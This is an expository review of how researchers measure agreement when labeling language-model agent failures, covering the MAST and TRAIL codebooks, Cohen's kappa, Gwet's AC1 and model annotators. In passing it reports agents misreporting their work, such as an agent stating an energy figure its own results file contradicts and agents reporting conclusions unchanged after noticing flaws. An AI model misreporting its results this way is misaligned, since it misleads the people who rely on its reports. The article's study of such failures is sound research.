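# Inter-annotator agreement when labeling language-model agent failures

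## Traces, failure categories and measures of agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material separately choose the same labels. Psychiatrists measure it for diagnoses and radiologists for image quality, usually to learn whether a set of categories is clear enough for people other than its inventors to use. Since about 2025, computer scientists have also measured it for the failures of language-model agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and acting on the results. Agents fail often, and to learn why, researchers read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into categories. Their conclusions, for example that agents mostly fail at checking their own work, depend on the sorting, so it matters whether a second reader would sort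 the same runs the same way.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the full record of one run, including the messages, the model's written reasoning, each tool call and what the tool returned. Logging software often divides a trace into spans, each recording a single unit of work, such as one call to a model, with its input and output. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 labeled traces in this form, with 1,987 spans in total. Runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take web research to answer, averaged about 8 spans, while runs on SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix real bugs in GitHub projects, averaged about 33.

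*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a trace in which a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address and a password. The phone agent looks up the documentation, which defines the username as the account's phone number, but tries the email address anyway and gets an error. It then tells the supervisor that the credentials are wrong and asks for the right ones, without mentioning that the username is the phone number. After more failed logins, the whole task fails.

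ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, produced correct programs for only a third of the tasks that Cemri and colleagues set it. That success rate doesn't show developers what to repair, because the agents might have misread the request, ignored one another or skipped the testing. Developers can find the most frequent problem by counting failures by category, then count again after changing the system to check whether the change fixed the problem they targeted.

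Counting failures requires a codebook, a written list of failure categories with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) describe the usual way of making one in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*. Annotators (the people who assign the labels) first read some samples alone and invent their own categories. They then meet to agree on names, write definitions, label more material, and add the cases they argued about as examples of what each category includes and excludes. Cemri and colleagues developed their codebook, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from the traces. It has 14 categories in three groups: poor specification, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

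An agreement score applies only to one codebook used on one kind of trace, because codebooks categorize failures differently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has 65 types of failure, and 63% of the failure episodes its researchers collected from GitHub fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST, however, draws finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The comparison also depended partly on judgment. When the researchers checked 50 episodes individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The type-by-type mapping had given 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to derive categories from their own traces, partly because its author's first list omitted the failures that turned out to dominate the project.

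### Why the work is slow

Traces are very long. The roughly 200 traces behind the April 2025 version of MAST averaged over 15,000 lines each. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) reproduces a caption saying that a later version draws on 1,642 traces. Deshpande and colleagues measured their traces in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Their average SWE-bench trace was about 617,000 tokens, and their longest GAIA trace was 7.5 million. They tested eight models in 2025, and many of the traces exceeded the models' context windows, the most text a model can take in at once. Three of the models could not process the SWE-bench traces at all.

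Annotators also have to read each trace closely. The TRAIL annotators went through the model and tool spans in order and recorded each error's span, category, evidence, description and severity. This took about 30 minutes for a GAIA trace and 40 for one from SWE-bench. Four rounds of checking by machine-learning researchers brought the totals to roughly 110 and 120 minutes. Nobody verified facts from outside the trace, which would have taken longer.

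Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar speeds for their benchmark, MP-Bench, in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each annotator needed about 31 minutes for a log from a hand-built agent system and about 14 minutes for one from an automatically generated system. These logs averaged 33 and 8 steps, respectively. Three annotators went through all 289 logs, which took about 346 expert-hours. For MAST, each annotator spent more than 20 hours labeling, and resolving disagreements took about 10 more hours.

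Annotators spend some of this time working backwards from the failure. Cemri and colleagues point out that when an agent acts without a piece of information it needed, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have received it and ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. These causes look much the same at the moment of failure, so the annotator has to search earlier in the trace to tell them apart.

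### Three labeling tasks

Researchers use "labeling failures" to mean at least three different tasks, and an agreement score for one task does not measure agreement on another.

In multi-label annotation, the annotator marks each category in the codebook as present or absent. MAST works this way, with 14 yes/no decisions per trace. For the failed login, an annotator could mark both that the phone agent withheld information and that the supervisor failed to ask for clarification.

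Other studies assign each trace a single primary label. Two people who noticed the same problems in the login trace can then disagree because they rank them differently. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, assigns one primary MAST category to each failed run and lists the rest as secondary. It reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label and cites for comparison the 94% accuracy that Cemri and colleagues obtained when a language model applied MAST. The two figures are hard to compare because the 94% is a share of yes/no decisions. Most of the 14 categories are absent from a typical trace, so an annotator can match many of those decisions by leaving categories unmarked. Agreement on the primary label is harder to reach because it requires choosing the same category out of 14.

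The remaining task is to locate the step responsible for the failure, often defined as the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented it. In the login trace this might be the supervisor's opening instruction, which contained the wrong kind of username, the phone agent's attempt to use it after reading the documentation, or the message in which the phone agent left out what it had read. The standard formulation, as In and colleagues describe it, is a function that takes a failed trace and returns a fixed set of steps. In practice the set usually has one member, as in Who&When, the first benchmark for the task. The MP-Bench annotators instead judged every step separately and could mark as many as they liked. In TRAIL, each error has both a category and a span marking its location, and the best model in 2025 scored only 11% on the two jointly.

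### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two annotators match. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen saw that annotators who do not know the right answer will still sometimes agree by guessing. Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for these chance matches.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

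The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose that two annotators each decide, for 100 traces, whether one failure category is present.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
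|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: yes** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Annotator A: no** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 10 + 80 = 90 of the 100 traces, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each says yes 15% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the traces and both would say no on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which makes chance agreement 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

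Agreement measures assume that the annotators worked independently. After labeling, most projects adjudicate disagreements through discussion, a vote or a further judge, and a score computed after that step would reflect the adjudication rather than the annotators' independent agreement. The agreement evidence for TRAIL is less direct. Reviewers went over 63 traces and changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But a reviewer who sees an existing label may keep it even if they would have chosen a different one when labeling from scratch.

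Researchers commonly describe agreement scores with verbal bands, and whether 0.61 counts as good depends on whose bands they use. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) lists three sets. On the Landis and Koch scale, the best known, 0.61 is the very bottom of "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). Altman calls the same range "good", and Fleiss calls everything from 0.40 to 0.75 "intermediate to good". McHugh's scale, which Cemri and colleagues cite, is stricter. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, it rates 0.60 to 0.79 as only "moderate" and starts "strong" at 0.80, because the error rate that "substantial" allows would hardly be acceptable in a laboratory. All these cut-offs are conventions, and nobody derived them from the harm that a wrong label does. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of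 how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, uses the Landis and Koch bands but concedes that they are arbitrary.

### What happens when a category is rare

Now suppose that the same annotators turn to a rarer failure.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: yes** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Annotator A: no** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

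The annotators again agree on 90 traces and disagree on 10, but each now says no 94% of the time. Chance agreement therefore rises to 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887. Observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.90, so kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), about 0.11.

The only change is in prevalence, the share of decisions in which the category is present. Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa a paradox, though here the low kappa seems to deserve attention. In the first table, at least one annotator saw the failure in 20 traces, and both saw it in 10 of them. In the second, at least one saw it in 11 traces, and both saw it in only one. The 89 traces in which neither annotator saw the failure are of little use to someone who wants to find it reliably.

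Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when a category is very common, just as when it is very rare. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a case in which two raters both say yes on 90 items, disagree on 10 and never both say no. Raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is slightly negative. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes evident once prevalence passes 60%.

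Failure categories are often rare. In the April 2025 version of MAST, about one in six of the failures counted was an agent repeating a step, while about one in six hundred was an agent ignoring another agent's input. Camporese and colleagues argue that a useful category has to be sparse, since one that applied to everything would not help tell cases apart. When they asked language models to label programmers' comments about security flaws, accuracy was above 75%, but correcting for chance cut it to about half that.

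Two alternative measures react much less to prevalence. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, keeps Cohen's formula but fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever the annotators' habits. The formula then reduces to

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

which is 0.80 for both tables. ("Bias" here means that one annotator says yes more often than the other, which happens in neither table.) Because PABAK is only raw agreement on a different scale, it cannot register any difference between the two cases.

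The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 also keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term. Gwet reasoned that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them is unsure and answers at random. If q is the average share of yes answers across the two annotators, then for yes/no decisions

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

The term 2q(1 − q) is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are yes. It shrinks as a category becomes rare, whereas the chance term in kappa grows. For the first table, 2q(1 − q) is 0.255 and AC1 is 0.87. For the second, 2q(1 − q) is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.89.

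| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The last two rows report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested and Shankar and Bangdiwala discuss. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both annotators, which is 20 out of 30 in the first table and 2 out of 12 in the second. These rows are probably the most informative for rare failures.

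Statisticians disagree about which measure is best. Wongpakaran and colleagues, one of whom is Gwet, recommend AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. Some complaints against kappa are fair. In one of the psychiatric comparisons by Wongpakaran and colleagues, two interviewers agreed that nine of ten patients did not have a disorder and split on the tenth, yet kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.89. Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. Moving a single trace in the second table from "both no" to "both yes" would raise it from 0.11 to 0.23. But AC1 is higher for the second table than for the first, even though the second table's annotators hardly ever agreed on where the failure was. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures. They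 also warn against ranking kappas from different studies except in broad terms, and against applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1.

### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three, researchers can average it over the pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, for which *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine* gives the formula. A trace's score is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. If two annotators choose one category and the third chooses another, one of the three pairs matches and the trace scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average score over all traces. To calculate chance agreement, researchers pool all the labels, find the share that each category received, and add up the squares of those shares. Observed and chance agreement then go into Cohen's formula. Geijer and colleagues note that the method requires the same number of labels for every item,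 which makes it a poor choice when some are missing.

Krippendorff's alpha allows gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and leaves out items with only one label, since there is nothing to compare that label with. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. Any mismatch between unordered categories counts fully, but for ranked labels, such as the low, medium and high severity ratings in TRAIL, a mismatch between neighbors counts for less. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers label 12 items with 7 of the 48 labels missing, and alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. Prevalence still affects alpha, which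 is 0.61 and 0.12 for the two tables of 100 traces, almost the same as kappa.

Agreement scores can depend as much on the labeling task as on the formula. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds independently labeled the same failed runs, using four categories adapted from MAST and a graph of the events in each run. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the primary category and 0.81 for the type of event at which the failure occurred. All three chose the same event in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. A fourth annotator then adjudicated and could overrule any of them.

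### Three views of the disagreement

Cemri and colleagues hold that annotators disagree mainly because definitions are vague, and that refining a codebook over several rounds makes the labels reproducible. A second view is that, given such a codebook, a language model prompted to apply it (a model annotator) can replace human annotators. A third view, held by In and colleagues, is that many failures have more than one valid explanation, so competent experts can label the same trace differently without any being wrong.

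## The case for refining the codebook until people agree

Two annotators can notice the same events in a trace and still choose different labels because the codebook doesn't say exactly what its categories cover. If an agent tests its program only by checking that it compiles, one annotator may record a missing test and the other a faulty test. One more sentence in the codebook would settle the question for every later trace. Cemri and colleagues think that disagreement about agent failures mostly comes from unclear definitions like this.

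On this view, low initial agreement means the codebook is unfinished. Annotators can finish it by labeling traces separately, comparing their labels, finding the wording that led to each disagreement and revising it. Agreement should then rise, even on traces that nobody discussed during the revision.

### How MAST took shape

Six experts began by reading about 150 traces from five agent systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev each imitate a software company, HyperAgent imitates a team of software engineers, the AppWorld agents operate simulated everyday apps, and AG2 is a general framework for building agents that talk to one another. The experts chose tasks that each system was meant to handle, rather than artificially hard ones.

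The experts started without a list of categories. They followed grounded theory, a method Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967, in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of testing ones chosen beforehand. The experts attached short descriptions to stretches of a trace, kept notes, and compared each new description with the existing ones. They stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure, then grouped the descriptions into a draft codebook.

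The draft recorded what the experts had seen, but they did not yet know whether people would apply it the same way, so three annotators separately labeled five of the traces. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.24, which Cemri and colleagues call very weak. If each annotator answered yes in a fifth of the decisions, chance agreement would be 68%, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 76% of decisions. With 14 categories and five traces, that would be about 17 disagreements in 70 decisions.

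The annotators then went back over the same five traces and edited the draft until they agreed on whether each failure was present in each trace. They redefined categories whose wording they had understood differently, split categories that covered several problems, merged ones they couldn't tell apart, added ones for failures that had no place in the draft, and deleted ones they didn't need. The MAST team spent roughly 10 hours just resolving disagreements through decisions like these.

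Some edits make a codebook harder to apply but more useful. MAST, for example, keeps withheld, ignored and lost information in separate categories. A single category for missing information would be easier for annotators but less useful to developers, who have to fix the three problems in different places. An editor who cared only about agreement could keep merging categories until few distinctions were left, but the MAST team still had 14 categories at the end.

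### Why each round needs fresh traces

The annotators discussed the five traces and edited the codebook until they agreed on all of them. If they had then labeled the same traces again, they might have agreed only because they remembered the outcome. They might also have written rules that fit only those five runs. Cemri and colleagues compare reusing the traces to testing a machine-learning model on its own training data. For round 2, the annotators therefore used the edited codebook to label five other traces separately, each from a different system.

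| Round | Traces | Codebook | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Draft | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 others | Edited after round 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5 others | Same as in round 2 | 0.84 |

Under the same assumption about yes answers, 0.92 corresponds to about 2 disagreements in 70 decisions and 0.84 to about 4. Five traces are too few to conclude much from that drop. The rise after round 1 is stronger evidence, because about 15 decisions would have to change to undo it.

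These round-by-round figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. Its main figure is 0.88, the average of rounds 2 and 3. The introduction presents 0.88 as the agreement on all 15 traces, but the average of all three rounds would be 0.67. Leaving out round 1 is reasonable if the aim is to describe the finished codebook, but 0.88 then covers ten traces.

The traces in rounds 2 and 3 had not been used in earlier editing, but the experts may already have read them. Cemri and colleagues took the first five traces from the pool of about 150 that the experts had read to write the draft, and they seem to have taken the others from it too. A harder test used two systems and benchmarks that had played no part in building the codebook, and kappa was 0.79. The two systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose agents, whereas three of the original five write software. The score is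 just below 0.80, where "strong" agreement begins on McHugh's scale, but far above 0.24, so the codebook was evidently not fitted only to the systems it came from.

### One boundary before and after a rule

The MAST categories for failed checking show how a short rule can remove many disagreements at once. In one run, ChatDev had to write a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the finished program expects pairs of coordinates. Without further guidance, one annotator might record that the agents disobeyed the task specification. Another might record a failure of verification, because ChatDev has a reviewer and a tester whose job was to catch such a mistake, and a third might record both.

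The argument for marking verification applies to nearly every failed run, because whenever a wrong result reaches the user, some check was missing or did not work. Annotators who accepted it would mark verification almost everywhere, and developers would learn very little from the category. Cemri and colleagues therefore attribute a failure to its origin rather than just to the verifier that missed it. Under that rule, all three annotators would mark the chess game as a disobeyed specification.

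MAST has two labels for faulty checking, and their wording overlaps. It defines "no or incomplete verification" as "(partial) omission of proper checking or confirmation of task outcomes or system outputs" and "incorrect verification" as "failure to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions". An agent that checks only whether a program compiles fits both definitions, since it has left out a proper check and failed to validate adequately.

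The examples distinguish incomplete from incorrect verification more clearly than the definitions do. Cemri and colleagues classify a ChatDev chess program as a case of incomplete verification. It passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but had bugs when it ran because the agents never tested it against the rules of chess. An annotator can infer that a shallow check counts as incomplete, so "incorrect" presumably applies to a check that looked at the right thing but reached the wrong verdict. The difference matters to developers because they would add a test to fix incomplete verification but repair an existing test to fix incorrect verification.

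The buggy chess program also shows why adding one rule tends to make another necessary. Its bugs presumably began as ordinary coding mistakes, but MAST has no category for them. An annotator looking for the origin therefore has to mark the missing test instead. A codebook writer could add a rule or a category for such cases.

Cemri and colleagues list the kinds of edits they made but don't report a score for each kind, so it is unclear how much of the rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.92 came from rules like the one about origins.

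### Rare failures give editors little to work with

Annotators usually discover that a definition is ambiguous when they disagree about how it applies to a trace, and some failures are rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many traces it takes to encounter each category at least once. Its researchers grouped the codebook's 26 detailed categories into 11 broader ones, and again into 6. They drew random samples of different sizes from 3,211 failed traces and checked which categories appeared.

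Samples of 50 traces contained all the broad categories but on average only 81% of the detailed ones. That average rose to 92% at 200 traces and 95% at 500, but even samples of 2,000 sometimes lacked a category. The slowest categories to appear included agreeing too readily with other agents and misreading a tool's output.

This gives some support to the MAST team's decision to stop reading at about 150 traces, at least for finding the main kinds of failure. Rounds of five traces are much less informative about rare kinds. In the later MAST counts, withholding information makes up only 0.85% of failures. Many sets of five traces would contain no case of it, and the three annotators would agree because they all left it unmarked. A high agreement score in such a round would not show whether they would recognize withheld information when it occurred.

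### Five rounds on research agents

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) refined a longer codebook on a larger sample in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The agents had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments, write a report and review their own work. This produced 800 traces of about 92 steps each, along with the agents' code, data and reports.

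As with MAST, the experts began without a checklist and grouped the failures they saw, ending with 45 types. Three of them independently labeled 50 of the 800 traces, then added, merged and clarified categories until they reached consensus. They went through five rounds, and kappa was 0.85 in the last one.

With 50 traces and 45 failure types, each annotator makes 2,250 decisions, compared with 70 in a MAST round, so a few changed labels would barely move the score. It is less clear what the score measures, because Fei and colleagues describe a single sample of 50 traces and do not say that later rounds used new ones. If the experts labeled the same 50 each time, they had already discussed them repeatedly by the fifth round, and the score of 0.85 would partly reflect what they remembered. Fei and colleagues also do not report scores for the first four rounds, so readers can't see how much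 editing the codebook helped.

Agreement also varied with the type of failure. Some failures leave evidence that anyone can find by comparing the agent's files. For example, one agent removed half of a neural network's connections and reported that the network then used about 596 picojoules of energy, but the agent's own results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network.

For other failures, annotators have to judge how the agent should have reasoned. In one run, the agent took its hypothesis from a published paper. When it reviewed its own work, it noted a gap in the evidence but never questioned the hypothesis. Fei and colleagues label this a lack of adversarial perspective. To agree with them, an annotator has to decide what a properly skeptical reviewer would have asked.

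This type belongs to Cognitive Depth & Adaptability, a group that contains 13 of the 45 types. Fei and colleagues treat the group's frequencies as less certain than the rest, but they give no separate agreement score for it. That gap is significant because the group makes up 27.6% of all the failures their model annotator counted. The group also includes the most common failure, in which an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then reports its conclusion unchanged. The model annotator found this failure in 82.5% of the traces.

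Careful wording can make even some of these judgments easier. Fei and colleagues based rules for the model annotator on earlier labeling mistakes. Under one rule, an agent gets credit for noticing a flaw only if it then acts on it, so the annotator can compare the self-review with the final conclusion instead of deciding how well the agent understood the problem. Under another, the annotator judges the code the agent delivered and ignores versions it abandoned.

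Such a rule is harder to imagine for an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis. Fei and colleagues point out that the trace then contains no alternative to compare with the one the agent pursued. An annotator can record that the agent considered only one hypothesis, but whether it should have considered others depends on the research question.

### Agreement before and after a discussion

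*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in agreement for a different kind of label. The paper uses a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a language model's choice of a wrong token. Two annotators separately judged whether these estimates explained the error. When an annotator judged that they did, he or she also recorded whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. The annotators then discussed the definitions and labeled a set of cases from EvalPlus, a coding benchmark.

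| Agreement on EvalPlus | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the estimates explain the error | 47.4% of 19 cases | 88.2% of 34 cases |
| Kind of error | 58.3% of 12 cases | 83.3% of 24 cases |

These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared with the kappas from the other studies. Each judgment had three possible labels, so two people choosing at random, with equal odds for each, would agree a third of the time. The first-round figures are poor by that standard.

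The case counts probably differ because the second set was new. The 19 and 34 cases add up to 53, which is also the number of EvalPlus failures that passed the study's filters (19.6% of 270). A rise on new cases is stronger evidence that the discussion helped, although the second set might have been easier. Both samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for agreement on the kind of error overlap, running from 32% to 81% before the discussion and from 64% to 93% after it. Tan and colleagues found initial agreement of 39% to 71% on two other benchmarks but report no scores after discussion for those.

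### What supporters conclude from the agreement

Cemri and colleagues take the high scores in rounds 2 and 3 to mean that developers can use MAST as a common vocabulary for deciding what to repair. For example, after noticing that many checks were superficial, they added a step to ChatDev that tests the program against the task's overall goal, and ChatDev's success rate improved by 15.6%. They also used the agreement to justify having a model annotator label the rest of their traces with the codebook.

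Other researchers have adopted the codebook. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses all 14 definitions, the examples and the original labeling prompt unchanged, and replaces only the model that applies them. After training with the paper's method, the share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with specification failures stayed at about 88%. This comparison depends on the definitions being as clear for these conversations as they were for the traces three people tested them on.

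Both teams make more modest claims about their codebooks. Cemri and colleagues call MAST a first step and do not claim that it covers every failure. They also warn that automated annotators may confuse categories with similar symptoms. Fei and colleagues do not present their 0.85 figure as equally valid for all 45 failure types. Neither team claims that its annotators would agree perfectly on new traces.

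## The case for letting language models do the labeling

If a codebook settles most borderline cases in writing, someone who didn't help write it should be able to apply it. Supporters of model annotators argue that a language model can do this too, because it can use the same definitions and examples as a new human annotator and label traces much faster. The TRAIL annotators needed at least 30 minutes per trace. At that pace, one person would need more than 800 hours to label the 1,642 traces in the later version of MAST once.

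Researchers want many labeled traces because small samples contain few cases of most failures. With a larger set, Cemri and colleagues could compare MetaGPT and ChatDev, two agent systems that imitate software companies, on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer specification and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

### How o1 labeled the MAST traces

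Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, to label traces. Each prompt contained a trace, the definitions of the 14 categories and worked examples from traces that people had labeled. o1 marked which categories were present and gave reasons. The team then compared o1's labels with the experts' on held-out traces from the human agreement rounds, and repeated the test without the worked examples.

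| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of o1's "present" marks that the experts also made. Recall is the share of the experts' "present" marks that o1 also made.

The scores imply that the experts marked a category present in about 16% of decisions, so an annotator who never marked anything would have been about 84% accurate, with a kappa of 0. Even with examples, o1 missed 23% of the failures that the experts marked, and the experts disagreed with about one in six of the failures o1 marked.

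Some MAST definitions, such as the two for faulty checking, are hard to tell apart without examples. The gain from adding examples therefore fits the idea that labels depend on how well a codebook explains its categories.

The test was small, though, because the held-out traces were only some of the 21 that humans had labeled. The kappa of 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus measures agreement among human annotators, so it doesn't show how well o1 labels traces from unfamiliar systems.

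After the test, o1 labeled all 1,642 traces. According to the paper's overview of the data, people also labeled 210 of them, leaving 1,432 labeled by o1 alone. The public dataset, *MAD*, stores the labels as 14 zeros and ones per trace, and other researchers now build on it.

### Labeling with MAST after o1

OpenAI has since replaced o1 with much stronger models, so o1's kappa of 0.77 is a poor guide to what a current model would score. Later work has expanded the use of MAST more than it has tested the labels.

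*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure categories with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The article gives no agreement score and doesn't say who or what assigned the labels. Models with higher task scores (75.5%, 28.6% and 12.4%, respectively) had fewer categories per failed run, as one would expect from sound labels. But an annotator who simply marked more categories in messier traces would produce the same pattern.

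The ITBench traces also show that a correct label may not identify a real problem. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained step repetition, which MAST counts as a failure. Sebin and colleagues point out that an engineer who has just applied a fix has good reason to query the same measurement several times.

*MASIF* (2026) includes a more direct check of a newer model, though not with the MAST categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from the MAST dataset, for what the paper calls implicit failures. Two people then audited 45 of the traces. They found 21 failures that the model had missed in 11 traces and nothing to add in the other 34. Only five of the 21 were found by both auditors, so each of the other 16 was missed by one person as well as the model.

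Model annotators can also disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models received the same failure definitions and inputs but disagreed on the detailed causes. Their disagreement is weak evidence against model annotators that read traces, because these three received only the system's final response and the correct answer. About three-quarters of the failures in that study produced a plausible but unusable response with no error message, and a person with only that information might also have had to guess at the cause.

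### The low scores on TRAIL

The strongest early evidence against model annotators came from TRAIL. Deshpande and colleagues asked models to read a whole trace and list each error with its span and one of more than 20 categories. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels on both span and category for 18% of errors in the GAIA traces and 5% in the SWE-bench traces.

o1 scored only 1.3% on the GAIA traces, and the SWE-bench traces were too long for it. It would be wrong to conclude that its MAST labels were worthless, since MAST never asked it where a failure happened. Locating an error in a long record is a separate skill, and the TRAIL scores fell as the traces got longer. The correlation between trace length and success at finding the right span was −0.38.

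Models had trouble recognizing some kinds of error, not just locating them. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures, in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. Models did better on invented statements. When Deshpande and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for identifying categories rose slightly, from 0.264 to 0.296.

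*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) repeated the whole-trace test with three newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three located errors in the GAIA traces less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. GPT-5.4 was better at naming the kinds of error present than any of the 2025 models tested earlier, but it still could not reliably locate them.

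### Judging one span at a time

Madvil and colleagues argue that the models were capable enough but researchers were using them badly. Their software gives GPT-5.4 one span at a time instead of the whole trace.

A trace is a tree with the whole run at the top, the agent's steps below it, and single model or tool calls as the leaves. For each model call, GPT-5.4 rates from 1 to 5 how well the output follows instructions and how sound the reasoning is. It also records whether the output is a valid answer, an evasion or an error. For each tool call, it rates whether the call did what it was meant to do and checks for error messages. It can use context from neighboring spans, and it explains each rating in a sentence or two.

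The software flags a span if any rating falls below a set threshold. It then marks every larger unit that contains a flagged span as failed, so a developer can start from the failed run and follow the marks down to the call that went wrong. The ratings don't correspond to TRAIL's categories, so a model translates each flagged span's ratings and explanations into a TRAIL category without judging the span again.

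Some failures can't be seen in any single span. For example, five identical searches may each look reasonable but together waste effort. GPT-5.4 therefore also rates the whole run on four points: whether the agent kept to its plan, whether its tool calls covered the goal, whether it repeated calls needlessly, and whether the final answer was complete.

Madvil and colleagues compared this method with GPT-5.4 reading each trace in one go.

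| | GAIA, whole trace | GAIA, span by span | SWE-bench, whole trace | SWE-bench, span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location accuracy | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Category F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Traces too long to judge | 6% | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Location accuracy is the share of spans flagged by the model that people also marked as containing an error. Joint accuracy is the share of the model's reported errors that match a human label on both span and category. By these definitions, neither measure penalizes the model for errors it missed, so a model that flagged only the most obvious errors could score well on both. Category F1 does count missed errors, because it combines precision and recall for each category. It then averages the results, weighted by how often people used each category.

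Category F1 improves much less than location accuracy. GPT-5.4 already identified the kinds of error in a trace fairly well, and judging span by span mainly helped it locate the errors.

Part of that gain may come from recording span identifiers correctly. People marked errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans, or 29%, so a judge that picked spans at random would have a location accuracy of roughly 0.29. When given whole traces, GPT-5.4 did no better than that on GAIA and far worse on SWE-bench. A score well below chance suggests that the model often gave the wrong identifier for a span, or one that didn't exist. A whole-trace judge has to copy a string of 16 letters and digits out of a document that may run to hundreds of thousands of words, whereas the span-by-span software already has the identifier of each span it sends.

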